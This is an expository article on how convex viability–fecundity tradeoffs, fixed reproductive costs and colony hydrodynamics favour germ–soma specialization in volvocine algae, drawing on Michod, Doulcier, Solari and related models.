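# Convex viability–fecundity tradeoffs and when reproductive specialization pays

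## Viability, fecundity and the shape of a tradeoff

Reproductive specialization is a division of labour in which some members of a group produce offspring and the others keep the group alive. It occurs in honeybee colonies and in animal bodies, where egg and sperm cells produce offspring and nearly all other cells keep the body alive. Much of the theory of how it evolves was developed around the volvocine green algae.

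The volvocine algae are freshwater algae that swim by beating whip-like threads called flagella, and their living species range from one cell to tens of thousands. *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single cell with two flagella. *Gonium* and *Eudorina* form colonies of 8 to 32 cells, all alike, and each cell produces a daughter colony. *Pleodorina* has 64 to 128 cells, some of which never reproduce. In *Volvox*, which has 500 to 50,000 cells, every cell specializes in either reproduction or survival functions such as swimming. Michod, Viossat and colleagues had this series in mind when they built the models in *Life-history evolution and the origin of multicellularity* (2006), which are the starting point for most later work.

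Survival and reproduction interfere with each other within a single cell. A *Chlamydomonas* cell has to absorb its flagella before it can divide, so it swims and reproduces at different times. *Group Transformation* (Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat, 2022) describes how *Volvox carteri* does both at once by using different cells. About 2,000 of its cells look much like *Chlamydomonas*, keep their flagella permanently and never divide. A few large cells without flagella do all the reproducing.

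### Why fitness is a product

Biologists split evolutionary success into viability, the capacity to survive, and fecundity, the capacity to produce offspring. For a cell in a group, viability (v) is what the cell adds to survival, either its own or the group's, and fecundity (b) is what it adds to the production of offspring or of new groups. V and B are the viability and fecundity of the whole group. In a volvocine colony, swimming clearly contributes to V, because a colony that sinks out of the light cannot photosynthesize.

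A cell has limited time, energy and material. Its reproductive effort, e, is the fraction of these resources, from 0 to 1, that goes to reproduction, leaving 1 − e for survival. (Doulcier and colleagues use e for effort toward viability, so their e corresponds to our 1 − e.) Cells with e at or near 0 are soma, the sterile cells that maintain the colony, and cells with e at or near 1 are germ. Both are specialists, while a cell that puts substantial effort into both survival and reproduction is a generalist.

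Viability and fecundity combine by multiplication when generations do not overlap. If a fraction v of newborns survive to adulthood, and each adult leaves b offspring and then dies, a newborn leaves vb offspring on average, so the population multiplies by vb every generation. For example, if each cell in a 16-cell colony makes one daughter colony and one newborn colony in ten survives to reproduce, the population multiplies by 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 per generation. If only one in twenty survives, the population shrinks to 0.8 times its size. When parents live on to breed again, the growth rate also depends on their later survival, so vb alone no longer gives it. Volvocine algae without separate germ and soma meet the condition because the parent colony dies as soon as its daughters hatch.

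Imbalance between v and b also lowers their product. Doulcier and colleagues picture fitness as the area of a rectangle with sides v and b. Lengthening one side adds little area when the other is short and none when the other is zero, so a cell living alone loses fitness if it specializes.

A cell in a group can specialize completely, because group fitness depends on the members' totals. Michod and colleagues define V as the sum of the members' viabilities v, B as the sum of their fecundities b, and group fitness W as VB. Suppose one cell of a pair only swims (v = 1, b = 0) and the other only reproduces (v = 0, b = 1). Each would have a fitness of zero alone, but together they have V = 1 and B = 1, so W = 1. The group's chance of survival is proportional to V, and the constant of proportionality doesn't matter when comparing groups of the same size.

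Adding up the cells' contributions ignores each cell's position and neighbours. This is a strong assumption, and Doulcier and colleagues call it perhaps the most controversial in the model. Michod and colleagues themselves doubted that viabilities add in large, integrated colonies, but they found that their main qualitative results hold without this assumption as long as fecundities still add.

### Convex, linear and concave curves

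Whether the pair of specialists does better than a pair of generalists depends on how much viability and fecundity a generalist can have at once. The tradeoff curve v(b) gives the highest viability a member can have at each level of fecundity b.

On a plot with fecundity on the horizontal axis and viability on the vertical axis, a pure germ cell lies at the far end of the horizontal axis and a pure soma cell at the top of the vertical axis. The straight line between them contains every weighted average of the two, and a linear tradeoff follows this line. A convex tradeoff curve lies below the line, so a cell that splits its effort equally between the two tasks achieves less than the average of the two specialists. Such a cell achieves more than that average if the curve is concave, because the curve then lies above the line.

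Michod and colleagues use an equivalent test that works at any point of the curve. It compares viability at a fecundity b\* with viability at two others, b₋ and b₊, which lie equal distances below and above b\*. The curve is strictly convex if v(b₋) + v(b₊) is greater than 2v(b\*) for every such choice, and strictly concave if it is always smaller. Two members that straddle b\* therefore supply the same total fecundity as two members at b\*, but more viability if the curve is convex and less if it is concave. This comparison is the basis for the theory's central result, that selection favours specialists on a convex curve and generalists on a concave one.

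A simple family of curves makes the shapes concrete:

b = e^α, v = (1 − e)^α.

Output is effort raised to the power α, the returns exponent. Returns accelerate when α is above 1, so that doubling the effort more than doubles the output, and diminish when α is below 1. Eliminating e gives the tradeoff curve, v = (1 − b^(1/α))^α.

| α | Tradeoff curve | Output at e = 0.1 | Output at e = 0.5 | Shape |
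|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | v = √(1 − b²) | b = 0.32, v = 0.95 | b = 0.71, v = 0.71 | concave |
| 1 | v = 1 − b | b = 0.10, v = 0.90 | b = 0.50, v = 0.50 | linear |
| 2 | v = (1 − √b)² | b = 0.01, v = 0.81 | b = 0.25, v = 0.25 | convex |

A pure germ cell and a pure soma cell average 0.5 viability and 0.5 fecundity in every row. A half-and-half member has only half as much of each when α = 2, and about 40 per cent more when α = 1/2. The column for e = 0.1 shows a soma cell that has begun to reproduce. With α = 2, it loses 19 per cent of its viability and gains only 1 per cent of a germ cell's fecundity. With α = 1/2, it loses 5 per cent and gains 32 per cent.

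The slope of the curve holds the general reason. A small increase in effort raises b at the rate αe^(α−1) and lowers v at the rate α(1 − e)^(α−1), so

dv/db = −((1 − e)/e)^(α−1).

As e goes from 0 to 1, the ratio (1 − e)/e falls from infinity to zero. If α is above 1, the curve is therefore steep at the soma end and flat at the germ end, so it sags. If α is below 1, the curve is flat at the soma end and steep at the germ end, so it bulges. At α = 1 the slope is −1 throughout.

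The family is convenient, but it obscures the fact that the two tasks may have different returns. If both returns accelerate, the curve is convex, and if both diminish, it is concave, whatever the exact formulas. If one accelerates and the other diminishes, the curve can be convex, concave or a mix of the two. For example, when b = e² and v = √(1 − e), the curve is convex while effort is below two thirds and concave above that. Michod and colleagues conclude that the shape of such a mixed curve is not enough to determine whether specialization is advantageous.

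Whether a tradeoff curve is convex also depends on the scale of measurement. A convex curve stays convex if we change the units of viability or fecundity, but it may not if we take logarithms. We should use the scale on which members' contributions add up, because we compare pairs of members by the sums of their contributions.

Even when drawn on the right scale, a tradeoff curve shows only which combinations of viability and fecundity are possible, as Doulcier and colleagues stress. Predicting which combination will evolve also requires a rule for fitness, such as W = VB, and the assumption that selection has had enough time and variation to reach the best point.

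### Levins's fitness sets and a trap in the naming

Richard Levins introduced the graphical version of this reasoning in 1962 and developed it in 1968 for a different problem, which was to find the type of organism that does best when reproduction takes place in two environments. Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2004) describe his method in *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes* before extending it. Each axis shows the average number of offspring in one environment. Every feasible type is a point, and Levins called the region of feasible points the fitness set. The outer edge of this region is the tradeoff curve. He drew contours of equal fitness over the region, and the best type is the feasible point on the highest contour. If the contours are straight, the best type is intermediate when the edge is concave and one of the two extremes when it is convex.

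Authors in this tradition often describe the shape of the set, while others describe the shape of its edge, and the two descriptions use opposite words for the same tradeoff. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In the first row of the table, the curve v = √(1 − b²) is a quarter of a circle and is concave. The region beneath it is a quarter of a disc, which is a convex set. So the statements "a convex fitness set favours generalists" and "a concave tradeoff favours generalists" agree, although they seem at first to contradict each other.

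Rueffler and colleagues spell out both pairings and avoid the ambiguity by calling a concave tradeoff weak and a convex one strong. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) likewise pairs weak tradeoffs with convex fitness sets and strong ones with concave sets. The problem persists in recent work because Chaturvedi and Chatterjee (2025) still use fitness sets in *Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments*. When it is unclear whether a text describes the tradeoff curve or the fitness set, readers can check the half-and-half member. If it falls short of the average of two specialists, the curve is convex in the sense used by Michod and colleagues.

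Levins's rule assumes straight fitness contours, so applying it to survival and reproduction needs care. The contours of the product vb are hyperbolas, which bend toward the origin. For a solitary cell with α = 2, fitness is e²(1 − e)², which is zero at both ends and peaks at 1/16 when e = 1/2. The cell therefore does best as a generalist even though the tradeoff is strongly convex, and Michod and colleagues draw the same conclusion for single-celled life whatever the curvature. Convexity rewards specialists only in a group, where the cells' contributions to viability and fecundity are summed separately before the two totals are multiplied.

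Levins also left out cases where a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Rueffler and colleagues wrote their paper largely to include those cases. They show that the contours then shift as the population evolves, and that the simple reading of the graph can fail.

### Breeding once, and being one sex

The curvature argument had been used to study whole organisms for some thirty years before anyone applied it to groups of cells. Schaffer (1974), in *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*, used it to ask why some organisms breed repeatedly while others put everything into breeding once and die. He found that if fertility and later survival and growth are all concave functions of reproductive effort, evolution leads to repeated breeding from any starting point. If they are convex, a single fatal bout of breeding will most often evolve, though a repeated-breeding alternative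 sometimes exists and may not last.

Schaffer thought that real functions were likely to mix the two shapes. In that case, breeding once and breeding repeatedly can both be stable, and which one evolves depends on the population's history. He suggested the salmon family as a possible example. Its genus *Oncorhynchus* includes the Pacific salmon that die after spawning, while many fish of the genus *Salmo* survive to spawn again.

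*Why be an hermaphrodite?* (Charnov, Maynard Smith and Bull, 1976) plots male success against female success. Selection favours hermaphrodites when an individual that divides its resources does better than the average of a pure male and a pure female, and separate sexes when it does worse. In a population with equal numbers of males and females and no self-fertilization, a hermaphrodite plant that makes 70 per cent of a male's pollen and 70 per cent of a female's seeds will leave more descendants than either sex. One that makes 30 per cent of each will leave fewer. Charnov's work on the sexes relied heavily on fitness sets, so the same confusion over terms applies to it.

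Michod and colleagues liken their result to Schaffer's, since an organism that breeds once specializes by age. It does not reproduce at early ages and does nothing but reproduce at the last. They also stress that Schaffer's question is different, because it concerns how one individual should spread its effort over a lifetime. When cells specialize, the distribution of reproductive effort among them changes, but the group's average need not. The theory also has to explain whether the cell or the colony counts as the individual.

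## Why specialists win on a convex curve and generalists on a concave one

Michod and colleagues treat the division of labour as an optimization problem. A group has N cells with the same tradeoff curve v. Cell i contributes bᵢ to fecundity and v(bᵢ) to viability. We can choose units so that a pure soma cell has v = 1 and b = 0, and a pure germ cell has v = 0 and b = 1. As before, the group's viability V and fecundity B are the sums of its cells' contributions, and its fitness W is VB. The problem is to find the N values of bᵢ that maximize W.

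Looking for the best group makes sense only if selection acts on whole groups. If cells within a group also competed, a cell that swam less and reproduced more could spread even while its group did worse. Michod and colleagues therefore assume that genetic variation within a group is negligible. Volvocine algae come close to this because the cells of a colony are clones, produced when a single cell divides a set number of times (three in *Gonium*, five in *Eudorina* and 8 to 16 in *Volvox*). In *Volvox carteri*, unequal divisions early in development also determine which cells become germ and which become soma.

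### Shifting reproduction from one cell to another

The proof compares a group with a slightly altered version of itself. Take two cells that both do some of each task, with bᵢ no larger than bⱼ. Cell i lowers its fecundity by a small amount δ, and cell j raises its own by δ. Total fecundity B stays the same, while viability changes by

ΔV = [v(bᵢ − δ) − v(bᵢ)] − [v(bⱼ) − v(bⱼ + δ)].

The first bracket is the viability that cell i gains by reproducing less, and the second is the viability that cell j loses by reproducing more. By the mean value theorem, each bracket equals δ times the steepness of the curve at some point on the stretch the cell crosses. A convex curve is steeper at low fecundity than at high, so the gain is larger than the loss. V therefore rises while B stays the same, so W rises.

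On the convex curve with α = 2, two generalists that each have fecundity b = 0.25 and viability v = 0.25 together supply 0.50 of each component. If one drops to b = 0.01 and the other rises to b = 0.49, their total fecundity is still 0.50, but their viabilities become 0.81 and 0.09, which total 0.90 instead of 0.50.

The best group on a convex curve therefore can't contain two cells of intermediate fecundity, because shifting fecundity from one to the other would improve the group. It may still contain one such cell, for instance when N is odd.

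On a concave curve, viability falls faster at higher fecundity, so moving two cells' fecundities apart lowers V and moving them together raises it. Suppose a pure soma cell and a pure germ cell on the curve v = √(1 − b²) both move to b = 0.5. They still supply 1 unit of fecundity, but their total viability rises from 1 to about 1.73. Any two cells with different fecundities can gain this way, so in the best group every cell has the same fecundity, the value of b that maximizes bv(b).

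A linear curve has the same steepness everywhere, and shifting reproduction between cells then changes nothing. With v = 1 − b, total viability is V = N − B however the cells divide the work, and group fitness is

W = (N − B)B.

W is largest at B = N/2, where it equals N²/4. A group of generalists at b = 0.5 reaches that maximum, as does a group of half germ and half soma, or any mixture with the same total B. Because these groups tie exactly, a small additional effect can decide which does best. Michod and colleagues found that any initial cost of reproduction favors specialists.

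The linear case also gives the best proportions of germ and soma for a convex curve. Between its ends, a convex curve lies below the straight line, so no group on the curve can exceed the line's maximum of N²/4. A group with an even number of cells reaches that maximum by specializing completely, half as germ and half as soma, because it then uses only the two ends, which the curve and the line share. Real colonies often have far more soma than germ, which the basic model does not predict.

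Much of this still holds under looser assumptions. The paired change raises V while holding B fixed, so it improves the group under any fitness rule in which more viability is better at the same fecundity. The equal split, however, depends on multiplying V by B. Group viability also need not be the sum of the cells' viabilities. Michod and colleagues let it be any strictly convex function of all the cells' fecundities, and consider shifting a small amount of fecundity between two intermediate cells in either direction. Convexity guarantees that the average group viability after the two possible shifts is higher than the starting value, so at least one shift must raise it. For a concave function, they must also assume that the cells are interchangeable, and then the best group is again uniform.

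### Curves that are partly convex

On a plot of the tradeoff, a group that mixes any two types of cell can reach any point on the straight line between them. The best such line does not always join the two ends of the curve, so curves that are partly convex and partly concave are harder to judge by eye.

Michod and colleagues derive two conditions that the best group must meet on a smooth curve of any shape. Any cell with intermediate fecundity must be at a point where the curve's slope equals −V/B, and at most one cell can be on a strictly convex stretch.

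We can apply this to the mixed curve from the previous section, b = e² and v = √(1 − e), which is convex while effort is below two thirds. The best uniform group puts e = 0.8 into reproduction and has a fitness of 0.286, calculated from per-cell averages instead of totals. Complete specialization, with half germ and half soma, is worse at 0.25. But a group with one quarter pure soma and three quarters at e = 8/9 has a higher fitness than either, 0.296. The reproducing cells in this group still swim a little. Sterile soma can therefore raise fitness even where a pure germ line does not, and comparing only the two extreme arrangements would not show this.

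### Why a cell on its own remains a generalist

A lone cell must do some of both tasks even on a convex curve, because its fitness is the product vb. Inside a group, a cell's own balance between the two tasks matters less.

Doulcier and colleagues write the fitness that one more cell adds to a group as

c = bV + vB + bv,

where V and B are now the totals of the other cells. The term bV is the newcomer's fecundity combined with the viability of the others, vB is its viability combined with their fecundity, and bv is what it would achieve alone. With no other cells, only bv is left. In a large group bv is small beside the other two terms, and a specialist can add a great deal even though its own product is zero.

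If the other cells supply V = 5 and B = 5, for instance, a pure soma or pure germ cell adds 5 to group fitness. A half-and-half cell adds 2.56 when α = 2 and 7.57 when α = 1/2. Because the other cells fix V and B, bV + vB is a weighted sum of the new cell's two outputs. Its contours are straight lines, so Levins's rule for straight contours applies more and more closely as the group grows.

This calculation changes one cell at a time, which is a harder test for specialists than changing a pair together. A cell that becomes soma adds viability but upsets the balance between V and B. Two generalist cells on a mildly convex curve (α = 1.2) have W = 0.76. If one becomes soma, W falls to 0.62, but it rises to 1 if the other becomes germ at the same time. In a group of ten on the same curve, one cell becoming soma is enough to raise W, from 18.9 to 19.3, because the other nine can still reproduce.

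Michod and colleagues found a similar effect of size in a simpler model, where existing cells keep their behaviour and only the newest cell can specialize. With an initial cost of reproduction, the loss from imbalance was the same at every colony size, but the advantage of becoming soma grew with the colony's fecundity.

How much this obstacle matters depends on how mutations act. Cells that share a developmental program can change together, and single-gene mutations in *Volvox carteri* alter whole classes of cells. In one such mutant, the somatic cells regenerate and become reproductive. A mutation that turned some cells into germ and others into soma would produce the paired change, and its benefit, in one step.

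### Three curves compared

The power-law family b = e^α, v = (1 − e)^α shows how large the advantage can be. From here on, V and B are averages per cell, which divides W by N² but doesn't change the ranking of groups of the same size.

In a group of half-and-half generalists, every cell has b = v = (1/2)^α. The averages are the same, so

W = (1/2)^α × (1/2)^α = 4^(−α).

In a group of half germ and half soma, both averages are 1/2 whatever the value of α, so W = 1/4.

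| α | Tradeoff curve | W, all generalists | W, half germ and half soma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | concave | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | linear | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | convex | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

The specialists' fitness is the same in every row because pure specialists never use the middle of the curve. The generalists' fitness falls by a factor of eight, from twice the specialists' when α = 1/2 to a quarter of it when α = 2.

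Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, checked this threshold in a different model, where cells can share viability but not fecundity, since two cells can't each do half of a cell division. A cell's reproduction is its own fecundity times its viability after sharing, and group fitness is the sum of reproduction over all cells. If all cells share equally with each other, each ends up with the average viability, and group fitness becomes proportional to VB. In simulations run for 1,000 generations with α between 0.5 and 1.5, specialists evolved in the fully connected group only when α was above 1.

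The result also depends on how much the cells share. Suppose each cell in a fully connected group puts a fraction β of its viability into a common pool and keeps the rest. Specialists then win only when αβ is greater than 1. The threshold is α = 1 with full sharing and α = 2 with half sharing. With no sharing, specialists never win, because each cell is in the same position as a lone cell. So a convex curve is enough for specialization only when the cells pool what they produce.

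*The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* describes accelerating returns to effort as a long-established requirement for division of labour. The requirement holds for a well-mixed group, but in Yanni's model, division of labour can sometimes evolve without accelerating returns when cells share only with their neighbours.

### The covariance effect

Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, expressed the group's advantage as a statistical identity. Let w = vb be the fitness a cell would have from its own viability and fecundity, and let w̄ be the average of w over the group. The covariance of v and b is the average of their products minus the product of their averages:

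Cov(v, b) = w̄ − VB.

Since W = VB, rearranging gives

W = w̄ − Cov(v, b).

The covariance is negative when cells with high viability tend to have low fecundity, as they do under a tradeoff. Subtracting it therefore makes the group's fitness, W, greater than the average fitness of its cells.

We can check the identity on the group that is half germ and half soma. Every cell has either v = 0 or b = 0, so w̄ = 0. The averages V and B are both 1/2, so the covariance is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. The identity then gives W = 0 + 1/4 = 1/4, as in the table. In a uniform group, v and b do not vary, so the covariance is zero and W equals the fitness of any one cell.

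The identity is true on every curve, so it cannot by itself explain why specialists win. Diversity among cells raises the covariance term but may lower average cell fitness, w̄, by more. Suppose a group of generalists, all with e = 0.5, is replaced by one in which half the cells put e = 0.1 into reproduction and half put in e = 0.9. On the concave curve with α = 1/2, the covariance term adds 0.1, but w̄ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so W drops from 0.5 to 0.4. On the convex curve with α = 2, the generalists' average fitness is only 0.063, so w̄ can fall only slightly. It drops to 0.008 while the covariance term adds 0.16, and W rises to 0.168.

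The bonus also depends on averaging v and b over the group's cells before multiplying them. If a group's fitness were instead the average of vb over its cells, no cell could make up for another's weakness in one component. Michod argues that averaging first suits volvocine algae better, because the cells' flagella jointly move the colony before any of the cells produce offspring. He expects a similar effect in other groups whose performance is the product of two averaged contributions that trade off, and gives the amount and efficiency of energy use in an organism as a possible example.

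### Michod's simulation

To test whether selection would produce the specialized arrangement, Michod simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six. The tradeoff was the convex curve v = e^(−4b), where e is the base of natural logarithms, not reproductive effort. Viability falls from 1 at b = 0 to 0.018 at b = 1, so even a full germ cell is slightly viable.

The cells began with reproductive efforts spread evenly between 0 and 1. In each generation, new groups formed from cells drawn at random across the parent groups, with fitter groups contributing more. Michod did not intend this mixing to represent real development, in which a colony grows from one cell. After 100 generations the cells had split into two types, one devoted to viability and the other to reproduction. A bell-shaped starting distribution gave nearly the same result.

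A lone cell on this curve does best at b = 0.25, where its fitness is 0.25 × e^(−1) = 0.092. A group split exactly evenly between the two specialist types has B = 0.5 and V = (1 + 0.018)/2 = 0.509, so W is about 0.255. The lone cell's fitness is 36 per cent of that, whereas Michod puts it at approximately half of what groups may obtain. Random regrouping explains at least part of the difference, because some groups get too many cells of one type by chance, which lowers average group fitness.

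With linear and concave curves, the simulated cells all ended up with the same effort, the one that is best for a lone cell. The proof predicts this for concave curves. With a linear curve, specialists and generalists tie in the optimization model, but only if each group has the right total fecundity. Groups of identical generalists always have it, while randomly assembled groups of specialists often don't, and a small disadvantage of this kind is enough for selection to remove the specialists.

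The simulation and the proof both leave out selection within groups, so we can't use either to determine whether specialization would survive cheating. They do show that close kinship is not sufficient for specialization. Michod points out that the cells of small volvocine colonies are clones too, but those colonies have no separate germ and soma.

### Does fitness move from the cells to the group?

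In the convex-curve simulation, average group fitness rose while the average of vb across cells fell almost to zero. In a group split evenly between germ and soma cells, that average would be 0.009, a tenth of what a lone generalist achieves. Michod interprets this as a transfer of fitness from the cell to the group. On his account, germ and soma cells are both altruists, because each type gives up the balance it would need to live alone and the group benefits. Dividing the group would now destroy its capacity to survive or reproduce, so he considers the group, rather than the cell, to be the individual.

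Doulcier and colleagues accept the model but object to the idea that fitness is transferred. That idea treats fitness like a liquid that can be poured from one container into another, whereas biologists use fitness to predict evolutionary success. Taken literally, it would also give a healthy soma cell a fitness of zero. Genetically identical cells in one body would differ in fitness, although calling a liver cell fitter than a brain cell makes no evolutionary sense. They make the same point about a queen bee and a worker, which have very different numbers of offspring but, in their view, the same inclusive fitness, a measure that includes effects on relatives.

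Comparing the fitness of cells with the fitness of groups raises a further difficulty. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, model a population of groups sorted by size. In each time step a group can grow, shrink, die or release offspring groups that start small. Once the proportion of groups of each size has settled, the number of groups multiplies by a constant factor λ in every step. The total number of cells is the number of groups of each size times the cells in each, summed over all sizes, so it also multiplies by λ. Measured over the same events, the fitness of cells and the fitness of groups both equal ln λ, so one can't rise while the other falls.

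The proof requires the distribution of group sizes to stabilize. If groups could grow or shrink indefinitely, fitness at the two levels could differ, but Bourrat and colleagues consider such unlimited growth or shrinkage unrealistic for these transitions.

Cell fitness appears to fall when researchers count different events for cells and for groups. They may follow cells only within one group's lifetime and ignore the births and deaths of groups, or they may ask how cells would fare if they could not form groups. Both measures of cell fitness can fall while group fitness rises. In experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, groups from evolved populations persisted better than ancestral ones over a full group generation, but their cells did worse in tests that covered only part of the life cycle. Bourrat and colleagues, some of whom had worked on those experiments, now regard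 that comparison as invalid because the timescales differ.

Shelton and Michod had by then developed a more careful version of the transfer idea. They define cell fitness as counterfactual, the fitness the cells would have without the effects of group life. This removes the paradox of living cells with zero fitness, and it fits the quantity vb well. A value near zero then means that a soma or germ cell could not manage alone, so vb is a useful measure of how much the cells depend on each other. Bourrat and colleagues agree that the measure is useful for detecting tradeoffs, but they don't see how a hypothetical quantity could be exported to a real group.

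They also argue that the decline in counterfactual fitness does not cause the transition. Yeast selected for settling quickly forms snowflake-shaped clusters, in which elongated cells pack better than round ones. Round cells do better alone, so the cells' counterfactual fitness, meaning the fitness they would have alone, falls as the clusters improve. If elongated cells had been better in both settings, selection within clusters would have favoured the same shape, but fitness would not have seemed to move from the cells to the cluster.

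Doulcier and colleagues instead treat fitness as a propensity, a summary of how many offspring an entity is likely to leave in a given environment. On this reading, the cell shifts its investment of energy from traits that help it live alone to traits that help in a group. The objection to a literal transfer seems right, since nothing in the model passes from cells to groups apart from their contributions to V and B. But the objection is to the interpretation, and Doulcier and colleagues say that the tradeoff mechanism is valid under either one. The paired-change proof compares only group totals and never uses the product vb of a cell inside a group, so specialists have the same advantage on a convex curve whatever we call that product.

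## How a fixed cost of reproduction makes the curve convex in large groups

The proof that specialists win on a convex curve assumes that the curve is convex. Michod and colleagues explain how an initial cost of reproduction, the effort a cell must put into reproduction before it yields any offspring, could make the curve convex. They argue that this cost increases with group size, and that group size therefore affects whether cells should specialize.

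### A daughter colony has to be built whole

Many cells double in size and then divide in two, but most volvocine algae finish growing before they start a series of divisions, a pattern called palintomy. A cell that will produce a colony of N = 2^d cells grows about N-fold in volume and then divides d times in quick succession. A *Gonium* cell making an 8-cell daughter grows about 8-fold, and a *Eudorina* cell making a 32-cell daughter about 32-fold.

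A volvocine embryo already has all the cells of the adult, so a daughter can't start with a few cells and add the rest later. After hatching, it grows only by enlarging its cells and the material between them. A parent cell that stops growing halfway has therefore used resources without producing an offspring that is smaller or takes fewer resources to make.

Doulcier and colleagues explain the effect on the tradeoff by following a soma cell as it shifts effort into reproduction. The cell's viability falls from the start, but its fecundity stays at zero until its effort passes a threshold, which we call e_N because it depends on colony size.

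Michod and colleagues draw this with straight lines. If a pure soma cell has v = 1 and a pure germ cell has b = 1, then v = 1 − e throughout, while

b = 0 when e is at most e_N, and b = (e − e_N)/(1 − e_N) when e is larger.

Eliminating e gives the tradeoff for any cell that reproduces at all:

v = (1 − e_N)(1 − b).

This is a straight line, but it meets the viability axis at 1 − e_N instead of 1. A sterile cell has viability v = 1, which is e_N above the end of the line. A cell gains this extra viability by giving up reproduction entirely. A solitary cell can't benefit from doing this, because it would leave no offspring.

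With e_N = 0.2, for example, a cell with half a germ cell's fecundity has a viability of 0.4. A soma cell and a germ cell average the same fecundity but a viability of 0.5. The curve is therefore convex by the test used earlier, even though viability falls linearly with fecundity once reproduction has begun.

### The weight and drag of embryos

The daughters of a volvocine colony develop inside it or on its surface, and the mother has to carry them. Solari, Kessler and Michod (2006), in *A Hydrodynamics Approach to the Evolution of Multicellularity*, worked out what this does to swimming. Volvocine algae are denser than water and sink unless they swim. When all N cells have flagella, a colony's upward speed is

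(Nf − gΔM)/(6πηR),

where f is the average upward force from one cell's flagella and gΔM is the colony's weight in water. The denominator represents drag, which increases with the colony's radius R and the viscosity of the water, η.

Weight grows faster than thrust as colonies get larger. If every cell in an N-cell colony makes an N-cell daughter, the colony has N times the thrust of a single cell, but its reproductive cells together grow to the volume of N × N small cells. Solari and colleagues took values for force, cell size and density from newly hatched *Chlamydomonas*. With those values, one cell's flagella can hold up about 29 cells of its own starting size. A colony of more than about 29 cells would therefore sink before its daughters were ready, unless some of its cells stayed small and kept swimming.

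The soma needed to prevent this rises steeply with size. If the reproductive cells also keep their flagella, the formula gives 56 per cent soma for a 64-cell colony, 78 per cent for a 128-cell colony and almost 99 per cent for a colony of 2,048. These estimates are rough. The *Pleodorina californica* colonies in the experiments averaged 95 cells and had 42 per cent soma, well below the 70 per cent the formula gives for that size. One reason may be that the calculation holds the force per cell constant, whereas Solari and colleagues found that a growing cell's force increases roughly in proportion to its radius.

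Solari and colleagues also found that larger colonies get less upward force from each cell. Across species, the force per cell fell as N^(−0.21), so each cell in a colony of 1,000 contributes about a quarter as much as a single-celled alga. They suggest that flagella near the poles of a sphere push less effectively, and that the flow created by the beating flagella adds drag.

Newly hatched *Volvox* swim fast. *Volvox rousseletii* swam about ten times faster than *Chlamydomonas*, and colonies slowed only as their cells and embryos grew. *Volvox carteri*, *V. obversus* and *V. tertius* stopped swimming once their daughters had formed, and calculations from their weight showed they would sink. A colony may be able to shorten this immobile stage when conditions are poor. When researchers kept *V. carteri* colonies with fully formed daughters in the dark for five hours, most daughters hatched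 early.

In large colonies, drag favors specialized germ cells as well as soma. A germ cell without flagella can sit inside the sphere, which makes the colony smaller and reduces its drag. In a colony with little soma, the thrust lost with the flagella matters more than the reduced drag, so it is better for reproductive cells to keep their flagella. Once nearly all the cells are soma, the lost thrust is negligible and the colony swims faster with its germ cells inside.

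*Volvox aureus* and *V. rousseletii* complicate the argument. Both could swim until their daughters hatched. They have lost palintomy, in which reproductive cells grow first and divide later. Their reproductive cells start small, and the embryo's cells grow between divisions, which spreads the cost over time. Yet both species have separate germ and soma. Biologists consider palintomy ancestral in this lineage, so the soma may have evolved before these species lost it. The soma may also have other uses. Solari, Ganguly and colleagues (2006), in *Multicellularity and the functional interdependence of motility and molecular transport*, argue that large colonies also need their flagella to stir the surrounding water, which brings in nutrients and removes waste.

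### On a linear curve, any cost is enough if cells change together

An initial cost breaks the tie between specialists and generalists on a linear curve. Using averages per cell, a group of half-and-half generalists has b = 1/2 and v = (1 − e_N)/2, so

W = (1 − e_N)/4.

A group that is half germ and half soma still has W = 1/4, because the fixed cost doesn't apply to soma cells and germ cells have no viability left to lose. Specialization therefore gives a higher W whenever e_N is above zero.

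The change from generalists to specialists can begin with a single pair of cells. In a group of ten generalists with an initial cost of 0.1, each cell has b = 0.5 and v = 0.45. Using totals instead of averages, the group has B = 5, V = 4.5 and W = 22.5. If one cell becomes soma and another becomes germ, B remains 5, but V rises by 0.1 to 4.6 and W rises to 23. Each further pair raises V by 0.1, until five soma and five germ cells give W = 25.

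The gain from each pair equals the initial cost of reproduction that the new soma cell avoids. Both cells incurred this cost before the change, but only the germ cell does afterwards. The pair produces as much as before because the germ cell puts all its remaining effort into offspring.

### When only one cell can change

A small initial cost may not be enough in Michod and colleagues' simpler model, where a group of generalists gains one cell and only that cell can specialize.

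Let B be the total fecundity of the existing cells, and let b_max be the fecundity of a pure germ cell, which we have set to 1. A new soma cell has v = 1 and b = 0, so it adds B to group fitness. A new half-and-half cell adds

(1 − e_N)(B + b_max/4).

The soma cell adds more when

e_N > b_max/(4B + b_max).

If the existing cells are half-and-half generalists, each supplies half of b_max. In a 4-cell colony, the other three supply 1.5 b_max, and the threshold is 1/7. In a 32-cell colony, the other 31 supply 15.5 b_max, and the threshold is 1/63. For a colony of N cells, counting the new one, the threshold is 1/(2N − 1).

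The threshold falls as colonies get larger because a soma cell's bonus helps all the offspring that the other cells produce. With an initial cost of 0.1, the bonus adds 0.15 units of group fitness in a 4-cell colony and 1.55 in a 32-cell colony, while the loss from imbalance is 0.225 in both. This initial cost is therefore too small to favour a single soma cell in the 4-cell colony, but more than large enough in the 32-cell colony.

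Large colonies have this advantage even if the initial cost is the same at every size. If the cost also rises with size, as the growth of the embryos suggests, larger colonies have both a higher cost and a lower threshold for soma.

In this model, a pure germ cell is never advantageous as the first specialist. The initial cost of reproduction has already left the existing cells' combined viability low relative to their fecundity, and a cell that adds only fecundity makes the imbalance worse. A new soma cell corrects the imbalance, so soma should appear before specialized germ. The calculations of thrust and drag support the same order.

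### Two thresholds on a concave curve

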